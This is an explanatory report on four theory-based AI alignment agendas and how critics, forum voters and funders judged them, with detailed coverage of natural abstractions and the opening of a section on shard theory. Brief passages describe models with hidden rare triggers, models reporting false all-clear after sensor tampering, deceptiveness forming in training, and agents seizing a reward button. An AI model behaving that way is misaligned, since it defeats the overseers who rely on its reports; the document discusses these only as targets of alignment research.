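# How funders, critics and reviewers judged four theory-based AI alignment agendas

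## The four research agendas and who has judged them

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Most alignment work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves, adjust the training data and test again. Between 2019 and 2023, a few small groups began looking for a theory of how neural networks learn and represent the world, because they doubted that anyone could make a very capable system safe without one. Their agendas are called natural abstractions, shard theory, developmental interpretability and heuristic explanations.

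This kind of theory earns no revenue and rarely improves benchmark scores, so other people's opinions of it have mattered a lot. Critics wrote long replies, readers of the web forum LessWrong voted on the founding posts, and funders decided whom to pay.

### Why alignment might need a theory

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well, and that the resulting networks may compute their answers in different ways. Two such networks can score the same on every test that resembles the training data and then behave differently in a new situation. The usual alignment methods, such as training on human preference ratings, change the data and so affect the model's internal structure only indirectly. A developer who doesn't know how data shapes that structure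 therefore can't be sure which of the possible networks she has built.

Even if developers wrote a specification so complete that only one behaviour fitted it perfectly, training might still settle on a simpler behaviour that fitted almost as well. This argument comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. In that theory, a simple, slightly inaccurate solution can beat a complicated, accurate one until there is enough data. Real networks don't learn by ideal Bayesian inference, so the argument is a reason for concern but not a prediction. In an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small networks did approach the simpler solution first and the more complex one later. But the simpler solution was the one that generalised, and the complex one was memorisation,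 so the experiment supports the ordering without showing whether the simple solution tends to be the dangerous one.

Some researchers reject this whole line of thought because they think experiment is enough, given that machine learning reached its present state with almost no theory of this kind. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply by comparing it to the steam engine. Tinkerers built the engine, but people died as engineers pushed it to higher pressures and temperatures, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it also shows that engines did useful work before the theory arrived. Other sceptics think understanding is desirable but out of reach, and would rather work on guardrails and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede more to this group. They note that researchers have found interpretable structure inside large language models, but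 accept that the degree of understanding safety needs may still be intractable. Four of the paper's eight authors are affiliated with Timaeus, the organisation behind developmental interpretability, so these replies come from proponents of theory.

The theory group of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, has a different reason for working on theory. When the success of an alignment method depends on something nobody knows, such as how future systems will generalise, ARC makes worst-case assumptions instead of extrapolating from today's models. Good test results on those models therefore give its researchers little reassurance.

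### Natural abstractions

A litre of gas contains more than ten billion trillion molecules. An observer doesn't need their positions to predict how the gas will affect something across the room an hour from now. Collisions scramble nearly all of that detail but leave the total energy unchanged, and the observer can work out almost everything still worth knowing from the energy, volume and amount of gas.

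John Wentworth, an independent researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has three parts. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters many causal steps away is much smaller than the system itself. The second is that these compact summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and the third is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page lists his posts on the subject from December 2019, and in April 2021 he announced a project to test the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. In a May 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that he had decent theorems about which information survives across many causal steps, but that the mathematics did not yet address which kinds of mind would converge.

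If the hypothesis is true, he wrote, it would "dramatically simplify" alignment. Researchers could expect to find recognisable concepts inside a neural network and to aim the system at the right one. It would also help with human values. People care about everyday things such as trees and trousers, and hardly at all about quantum fields, so a good account of abstraction would narrow the set of things an AI might need to learn to value. Success would be a mathematical method that takes any system, such as a water bottle or a trained network, and returns the concepts a person would recognise in it.

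It is harder to say what would count as failure. In the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader objected that cultures and academic fields carve up the world differently. Wentworth, answering a different reader, said he didn't expect every mind to use every abstraction. Islanders near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claimed that two minds which both have the concept won't hold versions that are arbitrarily close yet different. Two capable systems with subtly mismatched concepts of the same thing would therefore refute his claim, but a difference in vocabulary would not. The objecting reader also separated a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one, and noted that only the second makes alignment much easier.

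### Shard theory

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. In *Shard Theory*, a sequence of posts that began on 14 July 2022, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argued that each reward strengthens the particular thoughts and habits that came before it. The result is a collection of influences on decisions, or "shards", each active only in some situations. Many people assume instead that a powerful system trained this way will end up wanting reward, or a single substitute for it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives a human example in which a friend smiles, the brain registers reward, and the thought of spending time with that friend carries more weight the next time it comes up. When Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, appeared on the podcast, AXRP (2023)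 described the two possibilities as ruthless optimisation and a mishmash of desires that depend on context.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Alex Turner, studied a maze-running program whose developers had trained it to reach a piece of cheese that always lay near the top-right corner. When the team put the cheese elsewhere, the program sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, the team used three measures of distance to predict whether it would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Straight-line closeness to the cheese mattered even after the team allowed for the number of steps needed to walk there. The team also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and by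 changing a single internal value they could often send the program towards a spot of their choosing. This is decent evidence that a small network can have more than one context-dependent goal. However, the predictions were only modestly better than a constant guess, and the network, with 3.5 million parameters, is far smaller than the systems that worry alignment researchers.

If shard theory is right, developers trying to align a system would have to learn which rewards, given at which points in training, produce which values. They would no longer have to find a reward that is safe to maximise, because the trained system would not be maximising it. A separate introduction, *Shard Theory: An Overview*, describes the aim as explaining the systematic relationships between reinforcement schedules and learned values. The theory would succeed if researchers could use it to predict an agent's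 values from its training before examining them. It would fail if capable agents turned out to pursue reward itself or, less dramatically, if its account fitted every outcome equally well after the fact.

### Developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 12 July 2023) proposed studying neural networks as they form during training, whereas most work on the insides of networks examines finished models. It proposed organising this study around sudden changes, which it called phase transitions, a term borrowed from physics. One of its two main motivating examples was the sudden appearance of induction heads in small language models. Early in training, such a model learns which word tends to follow which. Later, over a short stretch of training, it can develop an induction head, a component that responds when a phrase starts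 to recur by finding the earlier occurrence and predicting whatever came next that time.

Singular learning theory supplies the mathematics, including the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is near a given set of weights. A lower value means an effectively simpler model. Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used it in *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* to divide a language model's training into discrete stages, and connected those stages to changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

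The agenda's modest promise for alignment was to show evaluators when something changed and in which weights. Its ambitious promise was to let developers intervene or stop training as deceptiveness or another dangerous trait began to form. Hoogland and colleagues were unusually explicit about how the agenda could fail. Only a small fraction of the important structures might form in transitions. Transitions might happen so constantly that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest, or each might involve most of the model. The structures they leave behind might also never add up to an understanding of the whole. The researchers planned to spend the first six months checking such basics. Timaeus, which some of them later founded, included the first of these worries in the strongest critique it knew, which was that nobody had yet shown how common phase transitions are or whether they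 make a good target for alignment.

### Heuristic explanations

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but mathematicians expect so for roughly the following reason. Near one million, about one number in fourteen is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, about one number in two hundred would begin a twin pair. Primes thin out so slowly that, as the numbers grow, the sum of these chances grows without limit. The independence assumption isn't strictly true, since if a number is odd, so is the number two above it, but correcting for this changes the estimate without changing the conclusion. The argument isn't a proof, but it is a reason to expect infinitely many twin primes, and someone who notices a further connection between the two numbers can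 revise it.

ARC wants arguments of this kind about neural networks, stated exactly enough that a computer could find and use them. It set out the problem in 2022, in work on formalising the presumption of independence. People who study the insides of networks already try to explain why a network behaves as it does, but their explanations are informal, whereas a heuristic explanation would be a mathematical object. A proof would be better still, but ARC considers that standard too strict to be feasible.

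ARC has two broad uses in mind for explanations of a model's behavior. The first is estimating the chance that a model will behave terribly on an input too rare for tests to find, for instance because the trigger lies behind a cryptographic scrambling function. An explanation that treated the scrambled output as random could give this estimate without finding the trigger. The second is detecting when a model reports that all is well because someone has tampered with the sensors. A person reading the report would see nothing odd, but an explanation of how the model normally produces such reports might show that this one was produced abnormally.

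For these uses to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour of a network must have an explanation. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, and a clear counterexample would be an obstacle for the agenda. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside catalogue of AI safety agendas, ARC now has a nearer target, which is to find methods whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from running the network on samples. The entry estimates that the effort has one to ten full-time workers. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates ten to fifty for the wider field of learning dynamics, which includes developmental interpretability.

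### The judges and their questions

Former colleagues know which approaches a group tried and dropped and how it chooses its next problem, which publications don't show. They are therefore well placed to judge whether the group can reach its goals. Empirical machine-learning researchers tend to ask whether the phenomenon a group studies exists in networks of realistic size, and whether a tool built on it outperforms a simpler alternative. Theorists with their own agendas examine whether the mathematics supports the group's conclusions.

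All of these people are asking about truth, but even they can judge an agenda differently from the work done on it. In a long comment on ARC's overview, one reader called the group's research useful and productive, but said they had seen no result to justify placing heuristic explanations at the root of so ambitious a plan. The reader compared this to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata. An ARC researcher called the comment probably the best critique of the agenda since work on it began, and did not claim to have fully rebutted it.

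Forum votes are a looser kind of judgment, and mostly show that readers found a post worth reading. LessWrong readers give posts points as they appear, and once a year they also nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year old to pick out those that have lasted. LessWrong lists a March 2023 critique of natural abstractions at 246 points and Wentworth's project announcement at 168. A reader could sensibly vote for both, so the scores don't show that readers sided with the critics. One reader praised Wentworth's September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* as a good report on work done, and in the same comment advised most people to wait for the final results.

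The smaller funders often have to decide whether one researcher, or a handful, is worth a salary for the next several months. These funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, whose part-time managers have published reasons for some of their grants; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pools the ratings of several recommenders; and the regrantors of Manifund, who each receive a budget to spend at their own discretion. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety research. Its large grants to organisations are harder to judge because they have to be compared with everything else the same money could buy.

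A funder can reasonably support a research agenda that a critic reasonably thinks is probably false. The funder may agree that the theory has only a one in ten chance of being right, but back it because success would be valuable enough and the researcher is good. Rejections are just as hard to interpret, because a funder may like an idea but turn down the application over its budget or timing.

### How far outside the judges were

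Most of the judges had ties to the people they judged. Timaeus's founding announcement lists Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, as both an adviser and one of the leading funders behind its first Manifund grant. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, employed Turner as a postdoctoral researcher when it published its friendly summary of shard theory. *Shard Theory: An Overview* came out of a training programme in which John Wentworth, the founder of the natural abstractions agenda, mentored "Team Shard". In a comment on the founding post of developmental interpretability, Wentworth also told Hoogland and colleagues that they had undersold their case for studying phase transitions.

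Critics also had ties to the agendas. Steven Byrnes, who explained on LessWrong in February 2023 why he was not working on natural abstractions, had given feedback on that same overview of shard theory. Ryan Greenblatt commented on a draft of ARC's overview, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some of his research as an example of the rival approach, guardrails at deployment. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed developmental interpretability for LessWrong, thought it might combine well with her own theoretical agenda.

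A mentor or an adviser who has seen the work in progress can judge it in more detail than a stranger could, but also has reasons to want it to go well. Praise is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a rival, and doubt when it comes from a friend. The voters on LessWrong mostly had no such personal stake, but they were the audience for whom Wentworth, Pope and Turner had been writing, and people who find an approach unpromising are less likely to read about it.

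## Critiques of natural abstractions

Wentworth developed natural abstractions in a long series of blog posts, most of which gave an example and a proof sketch instead of a full proof. By early 2023, it was hard for anyone else to tell which parts he had proved and which he only believed. Two reviews that March tried to distinguish them.

The longer of the two reviews was *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan. They met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, showed him a draft, and wrote out full proofs of two of his theorems. The other review came from Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea himself at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. All four were glad that somebody was working on the problem, but they complained that Wentworth had made less progress than his writing suggested.

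### What the hypothesis claims

Jenner and colleagues thought readers were treating two claims as one. The universality hypothesis is that many kinds of mind learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions consist of information that a system stores in many places at once. For example, an observer can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of the metal, by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and measuring the distance to the axle. The jitter of one atom leaves no trace in a distant patch, so on Wentworth's account only the gear's speed can be a natural abstraction. But minds might converge on the same concepts for reasons unrelated to redundancy, so the universality hypothesis could be true even if the redundant information hypothesis is false.

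The three critics then divided the two hypotheses, along with the background assumption that the universe allows good summaries, into nine smaller claims, including some that Wentworth had rarely discussed. One is that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A mind could track a gear's speed and its temperature separately, or it could track some weighted sum of the two. If every weighting worked equally well, there would be a continuous family of concepts and no reason for two minds to settle on the same one. Another claim is that most information isn't redundant. If it were, saying that our concepts are redundant would mean little. Wentworth's explanation is that physical influences travel step by step, and noise and chaos destroy most of the detail on the way. He told the critics that he was less sure of his specific mathematical definitions of redundancy than of most of the other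 claims.

The evidence for universality was mixed in 2023. Jenner and colleagues noted that image networks often develop similar internal circuits, and that language models of many sizes develop components resembling induction heads. But different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently on new tasks. In a study that Chan co-wrote, networks trained on small algebra problems learned different representations, even with the same architecture and data order.

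### The two theorems

Wentworth's Telephone theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line and each hears only the player before. It concerns a chain of variables X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … in which each variable depends on earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The information that Xₙ carries about X₀ can never rise along the chain or fall below zero, so the losses must shrink towards zero. Far enough down the chain, each variable therefore supports almost the same predictions about X₀ as the next one. More exactly, if fₙ(Xₙ) is the probability distribution of X₀ given Xₙ, then fₙ(Xₙ) keeps everything that Xₙ reveals about X₀ and converges in probability to a limit as n grows.

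Wentworth took that limit to be the abstraction, meaning whatever still matters far away. He valued the theorem because he wanted to compute abstractions in real systems. Writing out how one part of a chair depends on another takes space that grows exponentially with the number of parts, while searching for quantities that are equal in two places is closer to solving equations.

In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Jenner and colleagues warned against reading too much into the theorem. It doesn't limit the size of the summary. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still holds and the "summary" is the whole message. Wentworth had nonetheless cited it as an argument that distant parts of a system interact through a low-dimensional summary. He had also written, in the update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that only quantities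 exactly equal in two parts of a system can carry information without loss. But fₙ(Xₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Xₙ₊₁) can differ at every step of the chain, as long as the differences keep shrinking. Wentworth had discussed this in his original post but left it out of the update.

The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem addresses a later stage of the problem, when a good summary is in hand but the distribution of the remaining details could still be too complicated to work with. The classical theorem covers independent samples. Roughly, if a fixed number of statistics captures everything the samples reveal about some unknown parameters, however many samples there are, then the samples come from an exponential family, a class of distributions with convenient formulas that includes the bell curve. Wentworth's version lets the variables depend on one another, provided each depends directly on only a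 few neighbours. If a short summary of the variables X still captures everything they reveal about the parameters Θ, then Θ affects nearly all of the variables only through a term exp(u(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(X)), where each gᵢ involves one small neighbourhood. A limited set of exceptions can take any form.

He hoped to replace Θ with redundant information and conclude that, given the abstraction, the low-level details follow an exponential family. In 2022 he thought he had a proof. By the time of the critique, he had told Jenner and colleagues that the proof was wrong and that he saw an 80% chance that the whole statement was wrong. They could prove the remaining theorem, apart from some technical conditions, but nobody had established its connection to abstraction.

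Soares had privately raised a different objection with Wentworth more than a year earlier. The theorem assumes that a short summary of the data exists, and Soares wanted to know why such summaries exist so often and when they take little computation. Assuming one at the start seemed to him close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth accepted this and said he had kept confusing the summary of the data with the parameters it summarised.

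### Objections to the theory

All of Wentworth's results were about quantities of information, so they couldn't distinguish a shared concept from a scrambled one. Suppose one mind stores a fact, and another stores it after passing it through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In information theory the two minds know exactly the same thing, because each version determines the other. But in practice nobody could recover the plain version from the scrambled one, so a scrambled concept would be useless to anyone trying to read an AI system. Wentworth agreed completely and replied that he had spent most of the past month working on this gap.

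Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the critique by Jenner and colleagues, pointed out a related omission. She argued that if the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, the theory has to deal with learning, including how much data and computation it takes to acquire a given concept. She conjectured that two agents in the same universe, with access to similar information, should eventually arrive at similar beliefs. But she thought even this would not be enough, since agents could agree about the world and still represent it quite differently.

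Wentworth and his critics disagreed more about the choice of variables. If two particles on a line are always either both on the left or both on the right, their two positions contain redundant information, because each position reveals which side the other particle is on. The same particles can also be described by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The distance need not reveal anything about the centre of mass, so the redundancy can disappear, although both descriptions are standard in physics. Every definition Wentworth had offered depended on first dividing the system into variables, and he had no theory of how to divide it.

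Wentworth replied that physics determines how to divide the world into variables. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat each patch of space and time as a unit rather than use variables that blend five distant patches. How a mind describes the contents of a single patch doesn't matter, because redescribing them leaves the information in that patch unchanged. Jenner was tentatively unconvinced. He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, even though that description isn't local. He also pointed out that many small local changes of description, made in overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a change that involves a great many variables. Locality probably does rule out most of the perverse descriptions, but Wentworth still needed a reason to exclude the non-local coordinates that physicists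 find useful, since an AI system might use them too.

The theorems also applied only in an infinite limit, while the abstractions people care about apply at intermediate distances. A gear's speed matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has erased all information about the gear. A theory of ordinary concepts would have to cover that middle range, and ideally explain whether it contains separate levels of abstraction or a smooth gradation. Wentworth agreed with this too. When Jenner suggested that most of the work would be turning the ideas into real statements about finite systems, Wentworth answered that the finite case had proved harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts.

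Several of the agenda's main claims had no theorem behind them. The results did not imply that different minds converge. They also did not imply that abstractions are discrete, because the mathematics defined only the total redundant information and did not divide it into separate concepts. Nor did they imply that the summaries are small, although Wentworth had once described this as "basically proven". He conceded that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. Physics had given him the intuition that few quantities are exactly conserved, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

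Wentworth also argued more broadly that formality can come too early. He didn't yet know the right way to handle approximations, so he had given his proofs only as much precision as he expected to survive a move to a better framework. He added that academics have an incentive to make their work easy to defend, which can slow the search for truth. Jenner partly sympathised and admitted he had done things in his own papers purely to make them easier to defend. But he thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster, and that the posts gave the impression that much of the theoretical work was finished. He and his co-authors also had evidence that informality had a drawback. Wentworth had written in one post that he hoped a mathematician would come along and tidy up the details, but it took about a year and a half for anyone to formalise his two main theorems.

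### Experiments and use for alignment

Wentworth has always regarded the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and he developed the theory to test it. In April 2021, and again that September and December, he expected to begin experiments soon. Two years after he announced the project, Jenner and colleagues could find no major test. Wentworth had tried some experiments but had not written them up. An attempt with Jeffery Andrade to compute the abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, basically failed. By Wentworth's own account, an attempt to find "local" abstractions in an image-generating network worked quite well.

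The appendix proposes a test on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Researchers would train a model to estimate how likely different images are, then look for the smallest summary of an image that makes its 784 pixels independent of one another. If the theory is broadly right, that summary should consist of the digit's identity and something about the handwriting. In a companion test, they would repeatedly redraw single pixels to fit the rest of the image and check whether an image of a six still shows a six. Jenner and colleagues listed serious problems with their own idea. One repeats the encoding objection: the summary might hold exactly the right information in a form nobody could read.

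Wentworth liked the proposal and said he had run similar simple checks on MNIST networks the previous summer. He said he wanted to find the right answers quickly, and ran experiments when they helped with that, not to build an impressive case for others. He also worried about testing the theory before he could tell whether he was measuring the right thing. This policy is reasonable for one researcher, but it gave outsiders almost no evidence to judge, and unpublished checks provide little support for a claim about minds in general.

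The critics were more favourable about how valuable the agenda would be if it succeeded. They saw four uses for it, two of them familiar from Wentworth: recognising concepts inside a network and describing what people value. The third was that knowing whether AI systems share human concepts would affect which other research is worth doing. The fourth was that a test for good definitions could speed up work on vague ideas such as "agency".

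They found all four plausible but questioned whether Wentworth's theory was the best route. Researchers examining real networks were already learning which concepts those networks share. It might also be possible to define values without a theory of abstraction, just as people can do much of probability theory without measure theory. They thought a general test for good definitions was unlikely, though worth pursuing, and noted that "agency" looks more like a mathematical concept than a physical one such as "tree".

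Wentworth was more optimistic about both values and definitions, but didn't think outsiders should find his case clear yet. He thought people would have to repeatedly try and fail to define agency themselves before they saw the need for a model of abstraction. He had a better argument about existing research on the insides of networks. Jenner and colleagues had suggested that someone who understands a network's inputs and how the network transforms them can work out what its internal parts mean. Wentworth answered that a neural network is already a complete description of how it transforms its inputs, so if such a description were enough, there would be nothing left to explain. Researchers had succeeded mostly with small, simple circuits such as edge detectors. Jenner agreed about this, but still wasn't sure how Wentworth meant to use a theory of abstraction on a large network.

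### Soares's review

Soares published his review on 28 March 2023, twelve days after the longer critique, which he considered better than his own. He had spent a great deal of time on Wentworth's ideas, including a delayed journey of about 36 hours during which he continually questioned Wentworth. His review concentrated on a theorem that belongs with the definition of redundancy in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. The definition uses a process that repeatedly picks one variable at random from a set and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others. Any information about the original values that remains however long the process runs must have been present in more than one variable. Wentworth claimed that, given this remaining information, any other finite piece of information about the system is irrelevant to variables far enough along an infinite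 sequence.

Soares didn't doubt that the theorem was true, but after trying some counterexamples he established that it needs infinitely many variables, and that the values for larger and larger finite systems don't approach the value for the infinite one. He wanted to understand concepts like "window", and objected, "There are only finitely many windows!" Physicists often accept formulas that work well in finite cases and break down at infinity. He thought Wentworth had the reverse, a result that worked at infinity but had no consequences for finite systems.

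Soares left his counterexamples as an exercise, so here is a simpler illustration, original to this report. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1, and each of n copies of the bit independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose n = 3, all three copies are 1, and the third is resampled. Given that the other two are 1, the hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%, so the new third copy will be 0 with probability 0.988 × 0.1 + 0.012 × 0.9, or about 11%. If it is 0 and one of the other copies is resampled next, the two remaining copies disagree, so the new value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Resampling can eventually turn any arrangement of the three copies into any other, so the only functions it conserves are constants, and the theorem leaves no abstraction.

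With infinitely many copies, the proportion of 1s is exactly 90% or exactly 10%, and resampling them one at a time never changes it, so the hidden bit survives. With 101 copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a billion trillion, so the majority will normally preserve the bit for an enormous number of resamplings. Most people would call the bit an abstraction of the 101 copies but would hesitate if there were only three, yet the theorem identifies no abstraction in either case. A useful finite version would measure how well the information survives, and Soares thought it quite plausible that somebody could find one.

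His other example was Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents are. Wentworth held that a market doesn't have circular preferences but does pass up certain gains. Suppose an outsider offers a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The outsider then offers a trade in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. If the market had accepted both trades, Alice and Bob would each be $2 better off. Soares answered that two capable people wouldn't miss these gains, because they could take both trades and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract before either knew whom the first trade would favour. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation. Soares wrote up the exchange as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, and Wentworth confirmed that the dialogue didn't importantly misrepresent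 his views.

The market example is about a separate topic, so it is weak evidence about abstractions. Soares used it because he suspected Wentworth's other technical claims had similar problems, though he admitted he had no refutation of them nearly as short. Wentworth replied that their discussions took place when he was most confident about how widely his mathematics applied, and that he had "definitely underestimated" the difficulty of the finite case. He doubted that this explained all of their disagreement. Another commenter, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had never felt misled, because Wentworth always told him the mathematics wasn't yet robust. The commenter acknowledged that someone who knew only the posts might have a different impression.

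Soares was still enthusiastic about the direction on balance, but he didn't expect it to achieve what Wentworth wanted. He guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a huge number of natural abstractions, and that the ones a particular mind used would depend on its architecture, training and goals. If so, researchers could fix the mathematics completely and still not learn from it which concepts an AI system has.

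### Natural latents

Soon afterwards, in *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), Wentworth proposed what he considered a better foundation than the Telephone theorem, which had been his main one for about a year and a half. In the new theorem, resampling runs for a finite number of steps, and parts of the system that are far enough apart are independent given the process's initial state. A reader pointed out that somebody still had to choose the boundaries between those parts.

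His work with David Lorell since then has centred on "natural latents". A latent is a variable in a model that helps explain the observed data but isn't directly observed, such as the temperature of a gas. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, September 2025) defines a latent as natural over two observed parts of the world if the parts are independent of each other once the latent is known (mediation) and each part on its own determines the latent (redundancy). Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two separate chunks of gas, because either chunk reveals it and the chunks have nothing else in common.

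Suppose two agents make identical predictions about the two parts but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. If the first agent's latent is natural, it can be read from either part, so it is something the parts have in common. Everything the parts have in common must pass through the second agent's latent, so the second latent must determine the first. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents guarantee translation under these assumptions. The second agent might use one of the two observed parts as its latent, so translation is guaranteed only if each part determines the first agent's latent.

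An approximate version of the theorem largely answers the objection about infinite limits. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits for each part, the second latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the first. Wentworth and Lorell applied this bound to two batches of 1,000 flips of a biased coin. Either batch leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which side came up more often in the first batch, so the coin's bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits.

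The copied bit also shows the improvement. The copies are independent given the hidden bit, so mediation holds exactly. A single copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, so the bound for a pair of copies is 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because the hidden bit contains only one bit. With ten copies split into two groups of five, each group leaves only 0.043 bits of uncertainty, and the bound falls below 0.09 bits. Unlike the resampling theorem, this one can be used to distinguish good finite cases from bad ones.

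Wentworth and Lorell answer the other objections less fully. They assume that the agents can agree on how to split the world into parts, which Jenner had disputed. They prove that one latent determines another, but not that anyone could compute the translation, so the scrambled concept is still possible. They also acknowledge that many systems have no natural latent. They argue only informally, from limited bandwidth and the need for robust reasoning, that real minds will favour natural latents when they exist.

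The assumption that both agents make identical predictions also matters more than it appears to. Wentworth and Lorell had already found a counterexample in which, by their measure, the agents' predictions differ only slightly. In it, a channel transmits a million bits and fails with a probability of about one in a million billion. One agent's natural latent contains a million bits of information, while the other's contains none. No bound proportional to the difference between the agents' predictions can exclude such cases, and two real minds will never make exactly the same predictions.

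In October 2025, outsiders found a mistake in a related result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed that redrawing a latent using only one of a system's two parts keeps the errors small. Wentworth and Lorell had intended the result as a step towards linking two versions of the redundancy condition. The version in *Natural Latents* is so strict that even a coin's bias fails it without some rounding, because a thousand flips leave the later decimal places unknown. An earlier post, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, used a looser version, in which each part need only give about as much information about the latent as the whole system does. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a latent meets the looser condition, another exists that meets the strict one almost as well.

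Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood checked the proof, found that it dropped a term that doesn't always become negligible, and built a counterexample. Wentworth and Lorell then thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. About two weeks later they had a partial repair. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved that both conditions still hold if one measures the errors with that divergence instead of the original Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can grow without limit when one distribution gives almost no probability to something the other allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed one bit, which makes the new result easier to prove but also weaker. Harwood later reported in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that he and Gillen were still trying to prove the step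 from the looser condition to the strict one.

This episode supports Jenner and colleagues' argument that a single counterexample can refute a formal claim, whereas a critic of a vague claim has to refute every reading of it. Gillen and Harwood took about six weeks to find the error in a precisely stated theorem, and Wentworth and Lorell could respond to the exact step that failed. The main theorem of the September paper doesn't rely on that step.

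*Natural Latents* contains no experiments on neural networks. As evidence that minds converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell cite other people's work, including the discovery of human-interpretable features in language models, the successful merging of separately trained networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues of whether different networks arrive at similar representations. These findings make the universality hypothesis more believable than it was in 2023. But the networks often learn from similar human-made data, which could explain much of the similarity. None of this work measured whether the shared features satisfy mediation and redundancy.

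## Critiques of shard theory

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts a mind will form, while shard theory is about which of them it will come to care about. Most critics of shard theory thought this was a good question but doubted that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had answered as much of it as they claimed.

### How rewards build shards

David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* uses the example of a baby and a lollipop to explain how shards form. The baby happens to get a red lollipop into its mouth, and the taste of sugar triggers reward in its brain. Through credit assignment, the brain identifies which recent computations led to the reward and makes them more likely to run in similar situations. If one of them was reaching for a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field, the baby will reach more readily the next time it sees one. Later, random crying may bring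 a lollipop close enough to set off the reaching. Credit assignment then strengthens the crying too, and the two computations form a chain. Computations like these are the simplest shards.

Meanwhile, the brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear. This gives it a model of the world that contains concepts such as juice. Pope and Turner think most shards attach to these concepts rather than to raw sensations or reward. When a child with a juice shard is planning, the shard pushes for plans that the model predicts will lead to juice. It does this in whatever way has worked before, perhaps by bringing a memory of juice to mind. A shard need not be able to plan, so the theory differs from those that describe the mind as a committee of small rational agents.

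Some shards become strategic. For example, a person's desire to be healthy may lead her to avoid walking past a sweet shop, so that her liking for sweets can't influence her or be reinforced further. Pope and Turner expect strategic shards to control more and more of an agent's decisions.

### Whether a trained agent wants reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reinforcement learning won't usually produce a reward optimizer, which he defined as an agent that, forced to choose between getting reward and doing the task, would reliably take the reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations the robot is using at the time, which are about rubbish, bins and arm movements. If the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it still has no motive to press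 it, because it has never been reinforced for thinking about reward. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

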